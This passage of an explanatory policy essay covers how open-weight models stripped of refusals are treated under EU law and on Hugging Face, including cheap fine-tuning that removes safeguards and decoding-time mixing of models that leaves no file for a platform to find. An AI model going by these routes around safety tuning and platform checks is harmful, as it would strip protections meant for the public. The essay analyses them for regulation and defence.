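GitHub has long faced a similar choice with security software. It allows research on malware and assumes good intentions, but may restrict a particular item in rare cases of very widespread abuse (*Active Malware or Exploits*). Hugging Face could be somewhat stricter with the most capable modified models by giving access only to researchers and defenders it has vetted. One of the modified versions of GLM-5.3 that remained online required users to accept conditions, but this is much weaker than checking who they are.

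### Who is responsible in law

The 2022 version of Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* makes uploaders solely responsible for their content and forbids removing references to its licence. Dropping a licence from a modified model could therefore break the platform's terms as well as the developer's.

These terms can't cancel Hugging Face's own legal duties. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for illegal material that users upload, provided it acts promptly once it learns of the material. The host has no general duty to search for such material. A model is not illegal just because it no longer refuses requests, so the platform would often have to decide for itself whether to act on a complaint about one.

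The EU's AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". The provider is the organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Storing someone else's model would not normally make Hugging Face its provider.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy, even for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

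Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. Under the Commission's test, the modification must have used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original's training computation, the threshold is a third of 10^25 calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains. Even above the threshold, the new provider has to document only the changes and the new training data.

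Removing refusals takes far less computation than the threshold. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, someone fine-tuning the whole model would have to use about 5 trillion tokens to reach a third of the original computation. A run on 10 million tokens would use only 1/500,000 of that amount, but could still severely damage the safeguards.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and they use computation only as an indication of whether a modification is significant. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, says the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator could argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computation it took. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether that argument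 is correct.

A test based on behaviour would be more useful for safety. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, consider comparing a model's abilities or individual answers before and after a modification. This could detect a model that had stopped refusing dangerous requests. They prepared the study for the Commission's research service, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

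### Would a combination of unmodified models count?

Combining models at decoding time would almost certainly not meet the computation test, because choosing mixing coefficients requires no training. Two unmodified models add nothing towards the threshold, whether their coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5 or 2 and −1.

The answer is less certain under the broader test, because a mixture can be more capable or less cautious than either of its components. But someone would first have to show that the mixture is a model. Recital 97 of the AI Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, treats models as components of AI systems and refers to modifying or fine-tuning them "into new models". Two unchanged models, a decoder and a user interface fit the description of a system better than that of a new model.

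A company that sold access to the mixture could therefore have duties as the provider of an AI system. These would depend largely on what the system was for. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a company that takes a system designed for a low-risk purpose and uses it in a high-risk field. Someone who ran the mixture at home for private purposes would have few or no duties under the Act.

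Training a new model to reproduce the mixture's predictions would make the computation test relevant again. It would also produce new parameters, which a platform could find if someone published them.

### Files a platform can find

Hugging Face can search for a modified model by name, compare its files with known copies, test its answers and delete it. Combining models at decoding time need not produce a new file. The user downloads two permitted models and sets the coefficients for combining their outputs on a private computer, so Hugging Face sees only two ordinary downloads.

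| What someone creates | What they could publish | What the platform can do |
|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuned model | New parameters | Test and remove them |
| A merged model | New parameters based on several parents | Test and remove them, and check each parent's licence |
| A shared recipe for combining models | A short text file with model names and coefficients | Remove the text, which is easy to copy or retype |
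| An online app that combines models | Code and a running service | Inspect the code, test the answers and shut it down |
| A private combination | Nothing | Nothing specific to the combination |

Downloading two models that could be combined is weak evidence of misuse. Many researchers download a model's pretrained and aligned versions to study what alignment changed, and most people who want two models have no plan to combine them. Blocking suspicious pairs would inconvenience these users, and someone determined to get both models could use two accounts.

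Modified files are still likely to cause more trouble in practice than decoding-time combinations, because downloading a file takes no special skill. To combine models at decoding time, each user has to run at least two models and find coefficients that give coherent answers, unless someone packages the combination as an app or trains a new model to imitate it. A platform that removes dangerous files therefore addresses the easier method, though it can't prevent users from combining models.

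Removal also has limits, because users can upload the models elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after the image-model platform Civitai announced a ban on models of real people in 2025, users organised to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Civitai had given uploaders some warning, which left them more time to copy the models than a sudden removal would have.

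### What platforms and inference hosts can still do

Hugging Face could start by automatically showing each model's ancestors and their licences, as *Don't Trust the Label* recommends. This would mainly help people who want to comply. When developers need others to follow a restriction, *Don't Trust the Label* advises using contracts or controlled access as well as a licence.

Hugging Face's partner Protect AI scans models on the platform for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a page from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. The scans protect users from harmful software hidden in a model's files, but they don't show whether the model would help someone write such software, so finding dangerous models requires other checks.

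Hugging Face could also test popular uploads. Refusal rates alone would not be enough to identify modified models, because even official releases such as GLM-5.2 may refuse very little. The platform would also need to measure dangerous abilities, starting with modified versions of the most capable models.

Inference hosts, which use their own computers to run models for customers, have much more control. They can apply safeguards at the service level and decide which decoding settings to offer. A host could let customers mix models for style or subject knowledge but keep the safety-tuned model's coefficient above a minimum. It could also test each combination it offers, since a small positive coefficient doesn't guarantee safe answers.

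Hosts often make little use of this control. Hugging Face runs apps as well as storing models, and *Unmoderated by Design*, an AI Forensics investigation into non-consensual intimate images, found almost no safeguards on these apps. Stan reported in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026) that seven of the nine leading image tools would undress a woman in response to a plain request, and that only 3% of the tools examined had any moderation.

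Hugging Face has sometimes intervened. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member told an app's creators that the company had flagged their app after a private report about images in its gallery. The creators could restore it by adding guardrails or removing the offending material. Hugging Face could require similar guardrails before apps go online, at least for those that edit photographs of people.

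This control works only if the host runs the software that produces the answers. If a customer rents a bare server and installs their own decoder, the hosting company may see only how much computing power they use. It can still check who the customer is and respond to reports of abuse, but it would have to inspect the customer's private work to see the coefficients.
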